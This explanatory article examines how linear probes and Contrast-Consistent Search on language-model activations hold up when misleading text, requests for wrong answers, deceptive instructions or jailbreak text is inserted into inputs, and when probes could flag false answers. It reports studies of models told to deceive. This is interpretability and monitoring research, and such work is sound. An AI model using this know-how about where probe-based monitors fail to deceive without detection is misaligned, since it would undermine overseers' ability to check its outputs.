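# How robust linear probes are to adversarial text inserted into model inputs

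## Linear probes, contrast pairs and inserted text

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes between reading a text and producing an answer. Researchers train probes to find out whether activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Because a probe uses only the activations, its result can differ from the model's output, and text that someone adds to the input can make them differ a lot.

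In *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting*, Nandi and colleagues (2023) put a request for the incorrect answer in front of ordinary questions. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, mostly followed the request, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 27%. The accuracy of a probe trained on the questions without the request fell from 81% to 80%. On another model, DeBERTa, a different insertion lowered the accuracy of both the probes and the model's answers.

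### What a probe reads

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer adds to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines this vector at a given layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. The activation $h$ that a probe reads is this vector at one chosen layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream vector with 4,096 entries.

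Most experimenters probe the activation at the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, explain that each position in a left-to-right model draws only on the text up to that point, so only the final position can draw on the whole input. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2-13B on a false statement, swapped in single activations from a matching true one, and measured how far the model's output moved toward "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the altered word, the end of the prompt, and the statement's last word and full stop. They placed their probes over the last word and full stop. A prefix comes before all of these positions, so the architecture allows it to affect the activations being probed.

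A probe's robustness also depends on the layer it is trained on, so a result for one layer needn't hold for the next. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onward the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes nearly always classified true statements containing "not" as false and false ones as true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A probe can therefore score well on its own test set while tracking something closer to sentence polarity than to truth.

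### Fitting a probe from labelled examples

A linear probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold:

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b, \qquad \text{predict "true" if } s(h) > 0.$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$, and one can picture it as a direction in activation space. The fitting methods differ in how they compute $w$.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. Difference in means needs no optimisation. It sets $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark also use a corrected version, $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each class.

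A made-up example shows why the choice can matter for inserted text. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average in the first entry of $h$ and not at all in the second, and that within each class both entries have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. Difference in means gives the direction (1, 0). The corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). It uses the second entry to cancel noise in the first, so it classifies data like the training data better. Now suppose a prefix raises the second entry by 2 on every input. The difference-in-means score doesn't change, but the corrected score drops by 1.6, which puts most true statements below the threshold. Logistic regression tends to tilt in a similar way, because it also adjusts for whatever interferes with separating the classes in its training set.

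In practice, directions fitted by different methods can be far apart. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies what happens inside a model when the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions. It reports a mean absolute cosine similarity of only 0.069 between the difference-in-means and logistic-regression directions, although both separated the classes cleanly. A value of 1 would mean the directions lie along the same line, and 0 would mean they are at right angles.

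A direction that works well for reading a concept also isn't necessarily the one the model acts on. Sadeghi and Becker compared reading with steering, which means adding a direction to the activation to change the model's behaviour. The best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means.

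### Contrast-Consistent Search

The UnifiedQA probe in the opening case came from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their idea is that truth follows a rule few other features do: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. CCS searches the activations for a direction that follows this rule.

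CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair, $x^+$ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ = "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on each text and stores the two last-token activations, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. A search that doesn't control for the last word would find that difference instead of the difference in truth.

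Separate mean-centring deals with the word. Over the whole set of questions, CCS averages all the "Yes" activations into $\mu^+$ and all the "No" activations into $\mu^-$, then subtracts from each activation the average of its own group:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

Subtracting each group's average centers both groups on zero and removes the constant offset between "Yes" texts and "No" texts. When the inputs contain inserted text, the choice of averages to subtract can affect how robust the probe looks.

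The probe then assigns each centred activation a probability of being true, $p(x) = \sigma(w^\top\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make two penalties small. The consistency loss asks the two probabilities to add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2.$$

On its own, this penalty would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss rules that out by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities toward zero:

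$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\,\}^2.$$

Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If the probe assigned 0.5 to both versions, the consistency loss would be 0 and the confidence loss would be 0.25. If it assigned 0 to both, the confidence loss would be 0 but the consistency loss would be 1.

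To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates it has of "Yes":

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big),$$

here (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". One thing remains open. A probe that had everything the wrong way round, with "No" at 1 and "Yes" at 0, would satisfy both penalties just as well, so the training can't tell which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues score both readings against the labels and keep the better one. An accuracy obtained that way can never fall below 50%.

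Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations. These averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Burns and colleagues note that CCS also requires a model that can evaluate whether the input is true and actually does so while processing it.

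### Scoring probes and answers

Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of inputs a probe classifies correctly with the cut-off set in training. It is easy to understand, but a shift in the scores can lower it. If three true statements score 2, 3 and 4, three false ones score −2, −3 and −4, and the cut-off is zero, accuracy is 100%. If a prefix then lowers every score by 5, all six fall below zero and accuracy drops to 50%, although the true statements still score above the false ones.

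AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the example, AUROC is 1 both before and after the prefix is added. High AUROC with very low accuracy suggests that the threshold no longer fits the scores. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe still separates the classes but scores negatives above positives, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did on negated statements.

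The model's zero-shot answer, given without worked examples, is the label to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favor one label regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues calibrate the answers. With $l_+$ and $l_-$ as the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", they count an answer as "Yes" only if $l_+ > l_- + \gamma$. They choose $\gamma$ so that half of all predictions are "Yes", which matches the equal numbers of each label in their datasets. This raised accuracy by about 5% on average. Calibration can correct a general bias toward "No", but not errors that are spread evenly between the two labels.

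### Kinds of inserted text

Inserted text is a prefix or suffix added to an input that otherwise stays the same. The experiments use four kinds.

The oldest kind of inserted text is a set of wrongly answered examples. Burns and colleagues prefixed their questions with a short quiz full of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would imitate the pattern. They found that a quiz with correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may work partly because it is out of place.

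Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to be dishonest and to assess factual statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, accuracy fell from 97% under a neutral instruction to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 98% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell only to 60%, and Mistral-7B from 96% to 92%. A model that guessed would get about half of these true-or-false questions right, so scores of 10% and 16% mean that the models knew the answers and followed the instruction to get them wrong.

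Mentioning a particular answer gives the model no instruction. Nandi and colleagues named one of the options just before the question, without calling it right or wrong. A retrieved passage that supports a wrong answer is similar, but it makes a claim the model might accept.

Jailbreak text accompanies a harmful request and is meant to make the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. Here the probe has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than true statements from false ones, and the relevant comparison is with whether the model refuses or complies.

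Much of the probe work uses models from 2022 to 2024, but false context still misleads newer models. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents 959 multiple-choice questions, built in October 2026, each with three short passages: a correct one, a false one, and one that is true but concerns a different year, place or entity. The false and out-of-scope passages support the same wrong answer, the lure. The test covered six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, each on the questions it answered correctly without any passage.

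| Passage shown | Lure chosen, passage alone | Lure chosen, correct passage added |
|---|---|---|
| True but out of scope | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

When models saw both the correct passage and the false one, they chose the lure 3.9% of the time if the correct passage came first and 38.1% if the false one did. Within the Qwen3 family, the lure rate for false passages alone rose from 64% at 8 billion parameters to 85% at 32 billion. Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in separate requests, whether the out-of-scope passage applied to the question. Even when a model correctly judged that it didn't, it still chose the lure 20.3% of the time when answering. Because the judging and the answering happened separately, these results can't show whether the model registers the mismatch as it answers, which is the sort of question people hope a probe can settle.

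The setting is narrow, since the models gave one-letter answers and the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. But larger commercial models are also susceptible. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave the answer that matched reality in 55% of the cases where it chose between reality and a misleading context. Every other frontier model tested did so in less than half of such cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was lowest at 14%. Models may also detect a conflict without reporting it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Gemini and two open-weight models flagged conflicts between a document and their own knowledge more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user.

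### Four quantities to keep apart

Readers can easily misread robustness results unless they distinguish four things. The truth is the original input's label, which the inserted text does not change. The model's answer is its output when the inserted text is present. The clean probe's reading comes from a probe trained only on inputs without inserted text and then frozen. The retrained probe's reading comes from a new probe trained on inputs that contain the inserted text, and it tests whether the information is still linearly readable in any direction. When the model's answer is wrong, the two probes' readings help narrow down what happened.

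| Clean probe | Retrained probe | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The direction learned on clean inputs still separates true from false |
| Wrong | Right | The information is still linearly readable, but the clean probe misses it |
| Wrong | Wrong | No linear probe of this kind finds it at this layer and token |

The clean probe can be wrong in two ways. If its accuracy is around 50%, either it no longer detects the distinction it was trained on or its threshold no longer fits the inputs. If its accuracy is far below 50%, its output has flipped along with the model's answer.

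The retrained probe can succeed even where the model fails every time. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained only on trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate out of roughly 50. The probe recovered the correct one with 0.739 accuracy, about 37 times chance. This shows that the answer is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A new probe can also rely on surface cues. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probes for errors planted in a model's context. Its clean and corrupted texts necessarily differ in the corrupted value, so the test also includes a type of error held out of training.

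The labels used for retraining also matter. Long and colleagues trained new probes under each instruction to predict the answer the model was told to give, and these probes did well even under the instruction to deceive. But when the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, reversing the sign of $w$ turns a probe for one into a probe for the other. High accuracy in that case doesn't show whether the activations represent the truth, the planned answer, or both.

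## The view that probes read a judgement the inserted text leaves alone

When a probe stays accurate while the model answers wrongly, a simple explanation is that the model first computes whether a statement is true and then, in a later step, selects an output. On this view, the inserted text disturbs only the later step, and the probe reads the earlier one. Burns and colleagues argue that because truth is a useful feature for many of the tasks in a model's training, training should produce an internal representation related to it, even in models that sometimes output falsehoods.

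If this explanation is right, a clean probe should lose little accuracy even when the model's answers become much less accurate. Probes should lose less accuracy on activations from early in the computation than on activations near the output. The wording of the inserted text also shouldn't matter much, as long as the question stays the same. The evidence for the first two predictions is fairly good for one model, UnifiedQA. The third prediction fails even for UnifiedQA, and the first also fails for other models.

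### A quiz with wrong answers

In the earliest test, Burns and colleagues put a quiz with absurd answers before their questions. They compared each model's calibrated answers with CCS and with logistic regression trained on labels, averaging over ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without the quiz and then with it.

| Model | Model's answer | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
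| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 90.5 → 90.3 |

UnifiedQA's answers got 9.5 points worse and CCS got slightly better, as the explanation predicts. But the quiz had very little effect on the other five models' answers. None lost more than three points, and RoBERTa and GPT-J gained a little. You can't learn much about whether a probe resists misleading text from a model that the text didn't mislead. On DeBERTa, the probe lost more than the answers did, 3.1 points against 0.8.

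The quiz also may not have made UnifiedQA give answers it would otherwise have rejected. Burns and colleagues looked at the 100 most probable output tokens on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. Without the quiz, the two labels were the most probable tokens. With it, the probability moved to tokens unrelated to sentiment, many of them numbers, because several of the quiz answers were numbers. The accuracy score still compares the probabilities of the two labels, even when neither is a likely output. Part of the 9.5-point fall may therefore come from the model failing to follow the answer format, which would also explain why a quiz with correct answers had much the same effect.

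That still fits the idea of a disturbed output step, and a second measurement on UnifiedQA supports it more directly. UnifiedQA's encoder processes the input, and its decoder generates the answer. The 83.8% comes from a probe on the encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder's activations instead, the quiz lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%. That loss of 7.5 points is close to the model's own loss of 9.5. With the same model, questions and method, the probe was robust to the quiz only on the encoder, which is further from the output.

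The encoder and decoder activations, however, come from different setups. Burns and colleagues collect encoder activations by giving the encoder the question and a candidate answer and leaving the decoder empty. They collect decoder activations by giving the encoder the question and the decoder the candidate answer. The encoder probe therefore classifies a finished question-and-answer text, in a run where the model isn't producing an answer. Its success shows that the encoder represents right and wrong finished texts differently, but not that the same information was present while the model was answering wrongly.

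It is also unclear whether the probes were trained on text containing the quiz. The quiz results use the same setting as the main results, in which CCS trains on 60% of a dataset and is tested on the other 40%. If both parts contained the quiz, CCS was retrained on the altered text, and a probe trained on clean text might have done worse. The same applies to the near-constant logistic-regression scores.

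### Is the probe just reading the output?

In one test, CCS recovered information that the model's output mostly lacked, as it must if it is to find a separate judgement. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. They gave it Amazon reviews with the label in the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the last token should carry little information about whether the label was right. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy using the activation at that token, while a score computed from the model's output there reached 71.6%. The prompts were not meant to mislead the model, however.

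The direction also worked outside the task they found it on. CCS probes trained on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, compared with 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A direction for "positive review" wouldn't help much with choosing the ending of a story, so this suggests that the direction represents something more general. The evidence is limited, though, because the normalisation used each new dataset's own averages. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, by contrast, found that both CCS and a supervised probe on LLaMA 30B failed to generalise "in very basic ways".

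### Asking for the wrong answer

Since the quiz misled only one model, Nandi and colleagues looked for more misleading text. They reused the ten datasets and every model family except T0, which left UnifiedQA, T5, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

They tried four insertions. The first was a request for the incorrect answer, placed before the question, and the second was the same request placed after it. The third named the incorrect answer before the question, without comment, and the fourth did the same with the correct answer.

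Nandi and colleagues applied three kinds of probe to the final layer. The first was CCS, trained on clean questions without labels. The second was logistic regression, trained on the same questions with labels, which shows how well a linear probe can do with supervision. The third was a baseline of 100 randomly generated probes, whose average accuracy shows what to expect from an arbitrary direction. Nandi and colleagues tested on altered questions, so their experiment is a proper test of probes trained on clean text.

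GPT-J's accuracy was 52.4% without inserted text, barely better than guessing, and hardly changed with it, so Nandi and colleagues dropped the model from the analysis. The accuracy of each of the other four models fell by more than 25 points, to below 50%, under at least one insertion. Naming an answer affected all four. The request after the question affected all but T5, and the request before the question affected only UnifiedQA and T5.

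That last insertion lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 85% to 27%, but lowered the accuracy of CCS only from 81% to 80%. A score so far below 50% means that UnifiedQA still distinguished right answers from wrong ones and then favoured the wrong ones, as did the models that Long and colleagues told to deceive.

### How often the probe was right when the model was wrong

Nandi and colleagues also found that, with the request in front, CCS and the model disagreed on 70% of questions, and CCS was right in 86% of those cases. Together with the model's 27% accuracy, these figures are enough to work out how often both were right, both were wrong, only CCS was right, and only the model was right.

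Each question has two possible answers, so when the probe and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probe alone was right on 0.70 × 0.86 = 60.2% of questions, and the model alone on 0.70 × 0.14 = 9.8%. The model was right on 27% overall, so both were right on 27 − 9.8 = 17.2% and both were wrong on the remaining 12.8%.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CCS right** | 17% | 60% | 77% |
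| **CCS wrong** | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| **Total** | 27% | 73% | 100% |

This gives CCS an accuracy of 77% instead of the reported 80%, probably because Nandi and colleagues calculated each figure separately for every dataset and then averaged. Multiplying two averages isn't the same as averaging the products, and the result is too low if CCS did best on the datasets with the most disagreement.

In the table, CCS was right on about 82% of the questions the model got wrong (60.2 out of 73) but on only 64% of those it got right (17.2 out of 27). On clean questions, the corresponding figures are 82% and 86%. We would expect this pattern if the model were following the request. It would then answer wrongly when it had assessed the question correctly, and correctly when it had made a mistake, so the probe would tend to fail on the questions the model had misjudged. The figures are rough, and the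 pattern might come from differences between easy and hard datasets rather than between individual questions. Still, it would be hard to explain if the model's assessment had simply become noise.

Under the strict definition in *Inside-Out*, a model has hidden knowledge if some function of its internal computations ranks answers more accurately than any function of its output probabilities. The model's stated answer is one function of the output. The opposite of that answer is another, and it would be right 73% of the time here. The probe is 53 points more accurate than the stated answers, but only about 7 points more accurate than the reversed ones, which are the best simple use of the output. Reversing the answers requires knowing about the request, and using the probe does not, but most of the information the probe recovered was also available in the output in reversed form.

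### Using disagreement to detect falsehoods

Nandi and colleagues suggest using CCS to detect false answers from UnifiedQA, by treating an answer as false when CCS disagrees with it. On clean questions, the two disagreed 24% of the time, and CCS was right in 51% of those cases, which is no better than chance. Under the altered prompts, CCS was right in more than 71% of disagreements, and in as many as the 86% reported above. No other model showed such a strong effect.

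The detector's usefulness depends on how often people insert misleading text. If 100 of 10,000 questions carry the request for a wrong answer, those 100 produce about 70 disagreements, and the answer is false in 60 of them. The 9,900 clean questions produce about 2,376 disagreements, and the answer is false in about 1,212. Of the 2,446 total warnings, 52% are correct and fewer than 3% come from questions with inserted text. The detector works well in an experiment where every input contains the request, but in ordinary use, warnings from clean questions would far outnumber those from inserted text unless the probe were much more accurate or something else flagged the suspicious inputs first.

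### Where the probes failed too

The UnifiedQA result comes from one of sixteen combinations of model and insertion, excluding GPT-J. In most cases where the model's accuracy fell, CCS and the supervised probe also lost accuracy, by a smaller but roughly proportional amount. The trained probes mostly stayed above chance, and the supervised ones did better than CCS. Even on UnifiedQA, CCS accuracy fell as low as 67% under another insertion, a loss of 14 points.

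A proportional loss counts against the idea that the inserted text never reaches the judgement. If that idea were right, the probe's accuracy should stay about the same whether the model loses 10 points or 50. Most of Nandi and colleagues' results instead suggest that the text affects both the activations and the answer, but affects the answer more.

The clearest failure is on DeBERTa, where accuracy dropped below 31% for every method when the incorrect answer appeared before the question. That is well below chance, so the probes' readings had reversed along with the model's answers. Nandi and colleagues also can't have used the altered questions to choose again which end of the CCS direction means "true", because that would have kept CCS accuracy at 50% or above. If "every method" includes the random probes, then the insertion shifted the activations so broadly that the change showed up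 even along arbitrary directions.

This insertion always names the wrong answer, so the word it names changes with the label, whereas a request is the same on every question. A probe that responded only to whether the final "Yes" or "No" matched the word mentioned earlier would get every question wrong, even if it detected nothing about truth. So the DeBERTa result could mean that the text changed the model's assessment, or that the repeated word masked that assessment in the activations. A constant request is easier for a probe to handle, because subtracting group averages can remove a shift common to all inputs.

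The architecture may matter as well. DeBERTa and RoBERTa have no decoder, so to get answers from them, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned them to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then took the difference between the scores for "follows" and "contradicts" as the answer. The answer and the probe's input both come from the end of the same network, so there is almost no later step where the inserted text could change the answer without also changing the probe's input. With UnifiedQA, a probe on the encoder has the whole decoder between it and the output. If Nandi and colleagues also probed the encoder, their most robust case also has the greatest distance between probe and answer. T5 has the same design and was the other model on which CCS stayed most stable.

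Nandi and colleagues hypothesize that the probe picks out the part of the representation closest in structure to its training data, so the added text affects the model's output but not the probe's. They also note that UnifiedQA is T5 trained further on answering questions, which could make its output unusually sensitive to anything in the prompt that looks like a question. T5 may also have a more prominent linear direction for truth than the other models.

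This is a plausible explanation of the UnifiedQA result, but it would apply equally to DeBERTa, where probes trained in the same way were affected by the text. Nandi and colleagues also did not compare activations with and without the insertion, which would be needed to find out whether the part the probe reads had changed. They name that comparison as future work, along with probes on intermediate layers. A better test of whether the model keeps its judgement but still follows the inserted text would also use models deliberately fine-tuned to err when a keyword appears, because the cause of their wrong answers is known.

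### Preference probes and answers that look good

A later study probed for preferences instead of truth, in models that people use as chatbots. Developers often have one language model judge which of two texts is better. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe could get a better judgement out of the same model than a prompt does.

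In their version of the contrast pair, the prompt shows two texts and asks which is better, and it ends once in "1" and once in "2". They subtract from each activation the average for prompts with the same ending, as CCS does, and then take the difference between the two activations in each pair. A supervised probe applies logistic regression to these differences. An unsupervised probe uses their top principal component, the direction along which they vary most, assuming that the preferred choice is the biggest remaining difference.

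The test of robustness uses LLMBar, a benchmark for models that judge how well an answer follows an instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built it from 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer follows the instruction. 100 ordinary pairs come from existing preference data. In the other 319, which are adversarial, the bad answer has a more polished tone or a better format, or responds well to a slightly different instruction. Expert annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time. GPT-4 with a plain prompt picked the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs.

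Maiya and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary subsets of the benchmark and tested them on the adversarial ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompting and both kinds of probe performed worse on the adversarial subsets, but the probes' performance dropped significantly less than prompting's on all but one of them. The result generally held for Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, and was most pronounced for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B.

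This supports the view in the broad sense that a model's activations can contain a better judgement than the one it outputs, and a probe trained on easy cases can recover some of that judgement in hard ones. But the misleading text in LLMBar is one of the two answers being evaluated, not a prefix or suffix added to an otherwise unchanged input, so the experiment can't show that a judgement survives inserted text.

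The way Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs may also favour probes. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair, in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. The remaining pairs are therefore ones on which prompted judges fail. If Llama's prompted judgements go wrong on the same pairs, prompting is at a disadvantage that a probe may not share. The selection also means that accuracy below chance isn't evidence of a hidden correct judgement here, although it was for UnifiedQA. A judge that always prefers the more polished answer will score below 50% if the wrong answer is usually the more polished one.

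The study has better evidence that the probes found something general. For example, an unsupervised probe trained on judgements of news summaries reached an F1 score of 0.99 at picking the more sensible ending of a short story. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The supervised version reached 0.87. Most of the unsupervised directions from six datasets were also similar to each other, with cosine similarities above 0.7 in absolute value, while the supervised ones had little in common.

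Maiya and colleagues then checked whether the model uses the probe's direction. They removed it from the last token's activation after every layer and had the model judge pairs of chatbot answers again. Its F1 score changed by at most 0.03. They take this as evidence that the probe had not found a feature the model relies on when it judges.

They suggest two reasons. The first is that activation space has so many dimensions that several directions could separate the classes equally well, so removing one leaves the others in place. The second is that the model may use different features to express a judgement than to assess one already in the text, and the probe reads the activation after the "1" or "2" has appeared. This second possibility would fit the gap in UnifiedQA very well, because the encoder probe also reads a text that already contains an answer. The gap would then mean that the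 probe reads the model's assessment of a completed answer, while the inserted text affects a different process that produces the answer.

### Current chat models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the CCS experiments with inserted text on a 2025 or 2026 chat model. This gap matters because the models tested are old and mostly have a different architecture. Chat models process text from left to right, and the only model of that kind in either experiment was GPT-J, whose answers were too close to guessing for the inserted text to mislead it. The robust results all come from networks with a separate encoder. The closest comparison is Long and colleagues' work, which gave newer Llama and Gemma models instructions to deceive, but probes retrained under each instruction don't show how well a probe trained on clean text would hold up.

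The advantage of probes over prompts seems to persist in newer models. In *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of 95 settings that range from creative writing to safety, probes on Qwen3-32B chose the preferred text with 78.1% accuracy. The best result from any reward model (a model trained to score texts by preference) or GPT-5.4 judge without examples was 70.1%. Optimising the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks. These tests didn't involve inserted text, so they show that the activations still contain useful information, but not how a misleading prefix would affect it.

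In one study of a recent chat model, changing the surrounding text changed the probe's readings. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes trained on which tasks Gemma-3-27B chooses when offered two. When a system prompt gave the model a different persona or otherwise shifted its choices, the probes still predicted them. A preference probe should change with the model's choices, but the same behaviour would be a failure in a truth probe, because a persona doesn't change whether Paris is in France. Maiya and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem for probes in general, since prompts that have a model simulate a more or less knowledgeable speaker can substantially affect a probe's readings.

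## The view that the gap comes from how probes and answers are measured

A probe can stay accurate while the model's answers become much less accurate, even if the model has no hidden judgement that differs from its answer. Both accuracies depend on the experimenter's choices, such as which averages to subtract, where to set the threshold and how many labelled examples to use for the probe and for the answers. Inserted text might shift the probe's scores and the model's scores by similar amounts, but the scoring procedure could cancel the shift for the probe and count it as error for the answers.

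This explanation assumes only that the model has ordinary sensitivity to its input. It accounts for much of the probes' behavior and some striking gaps on the output side, but not for UnifiedQA's fall to 27%.

### What centring removes

Write $h_i$ for the activation on input $i$ without inserted text, and $h_i'$ for the activation with it. The change always splits into two parts:

$$h_i' = h_i + c + r_i.$$

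Here $c$ is the average change over all the inputs in the test, and $r_i$ is the remainder for input $i$. The remainders average zero by construction. The clean probe's score on the altered input is then

$$s_i' = s_i + w^\top c + w^\top r_i.$$

The common shift $c$ can be large, since a prefix adds the same new words and often a new topic to every input. But it adds the same number to every score, and centring the altered activations on their own average removes it. After that, only the part of the remainder that lies along $w$ can change the probe's answers, so changes in the other few thousand dimensions don't affect its accuracy.

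Suppose true statements score +1 and false ones −1 on clean inputs, in equal numbers, with the threshold at zero.

| Effect of the inserted text | True score | False score | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy after centring | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| +3 on every input | +4 | +2 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| −1.5 on true, +1.5 on false | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
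| Both shifts together | +2.5 | +3.5 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

Centring completely corrects the common shift but has no effect on the label-dependent shift, because that shift averages to zero. In the last row, the probe classifies every statement as true at the old threshold and scores 50%, as it might if it could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones. Its accuracy falls to 0% after centring because it was already scoring false statements higher than true ones.

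The repair works only if every input in the batch contains the same inserted text. If half the inputs are altered, and the alteration shifts their scores by +3, the overall average is 1.5. After centring, every altered statement scores above zero and every unaltered one below, so accuracy is 50% again.

CCS also needs roughly equal numbers of each label, and it does worse without them, as the title of *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* indicates. One reason is that centring can subtract most of the truth signal. If true texts score +1, false texts score −1, and "Yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, the "Yes" texts average +0.8 and the "No" texts average −0.8. For questions whose answer is "Yes", subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between the true and the false text from 2 to 0.4, so a much smaller remainder is enough to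 reverse it.

### What a contrast pair removes

CCS has a further protection, which doesn't depend on batches. It answers "Yes" when the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above one half, which is the same as

$$p(x^+) > p(x^-) \iff w^\top\tilde\phi(x^+) > w^\top\tilde\phi(x^-),$$

because both halves of the pair go through the same $w$, $b$ and sigmoid. The answer depends only on which half scores higher. Anything the inserted text does equally to both halves cancels, even if it differs from one question to the next and even if nobody re-centres the activations.

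The cancellation fails when the inserted text shifts the scores of the two halves by different amounts. Suppose a prefix adds 3 to the score of every text ending in "Yes" and nothing to those ending in "No". On a question whose right answer is "No", the "Yes" half now scores −1 + 3 = 2 and the "No" half scores 1, so CCS wrongly answers "Yes". It answers "Yes" to every question and gets 50% right. Subtracting each group's new average fixes this, because the difference between the two shifts is the same for every question. Any part of that difference that varies from question to question would remain after both the cancellation and the subtraction.

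The supervised probes are slightly less protected against a change common to both activations. Burns and colleagues fit logistic regression to the two activations side by side, with separate weights for each, so a shared change $d$ adds $(w_+ + w_-)^\top d$ to the score. This term is guaranteed to vanish only if the two sets of weights are exact opposites. The preference probes of Maiya and colleagues work on the difference between the two activations, so a shared change cancels exactly.

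The model's own answer comes from a single run, so the experimenter has no second activation to subtract. Balanced calibration removes from the answers a bias toward one label that is the same on every question, as centring does for activations. It can't remove a bias that varies between questions, but a contrast pair can if the bias affects both halves equally. Some of the probe's advantage under inserted text may therefore come from having two runs to compare.

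### Fixed requests and named answers

The decomposition shows why a probe can handle a fixed request more easily than a prefix that names the wrong answer.

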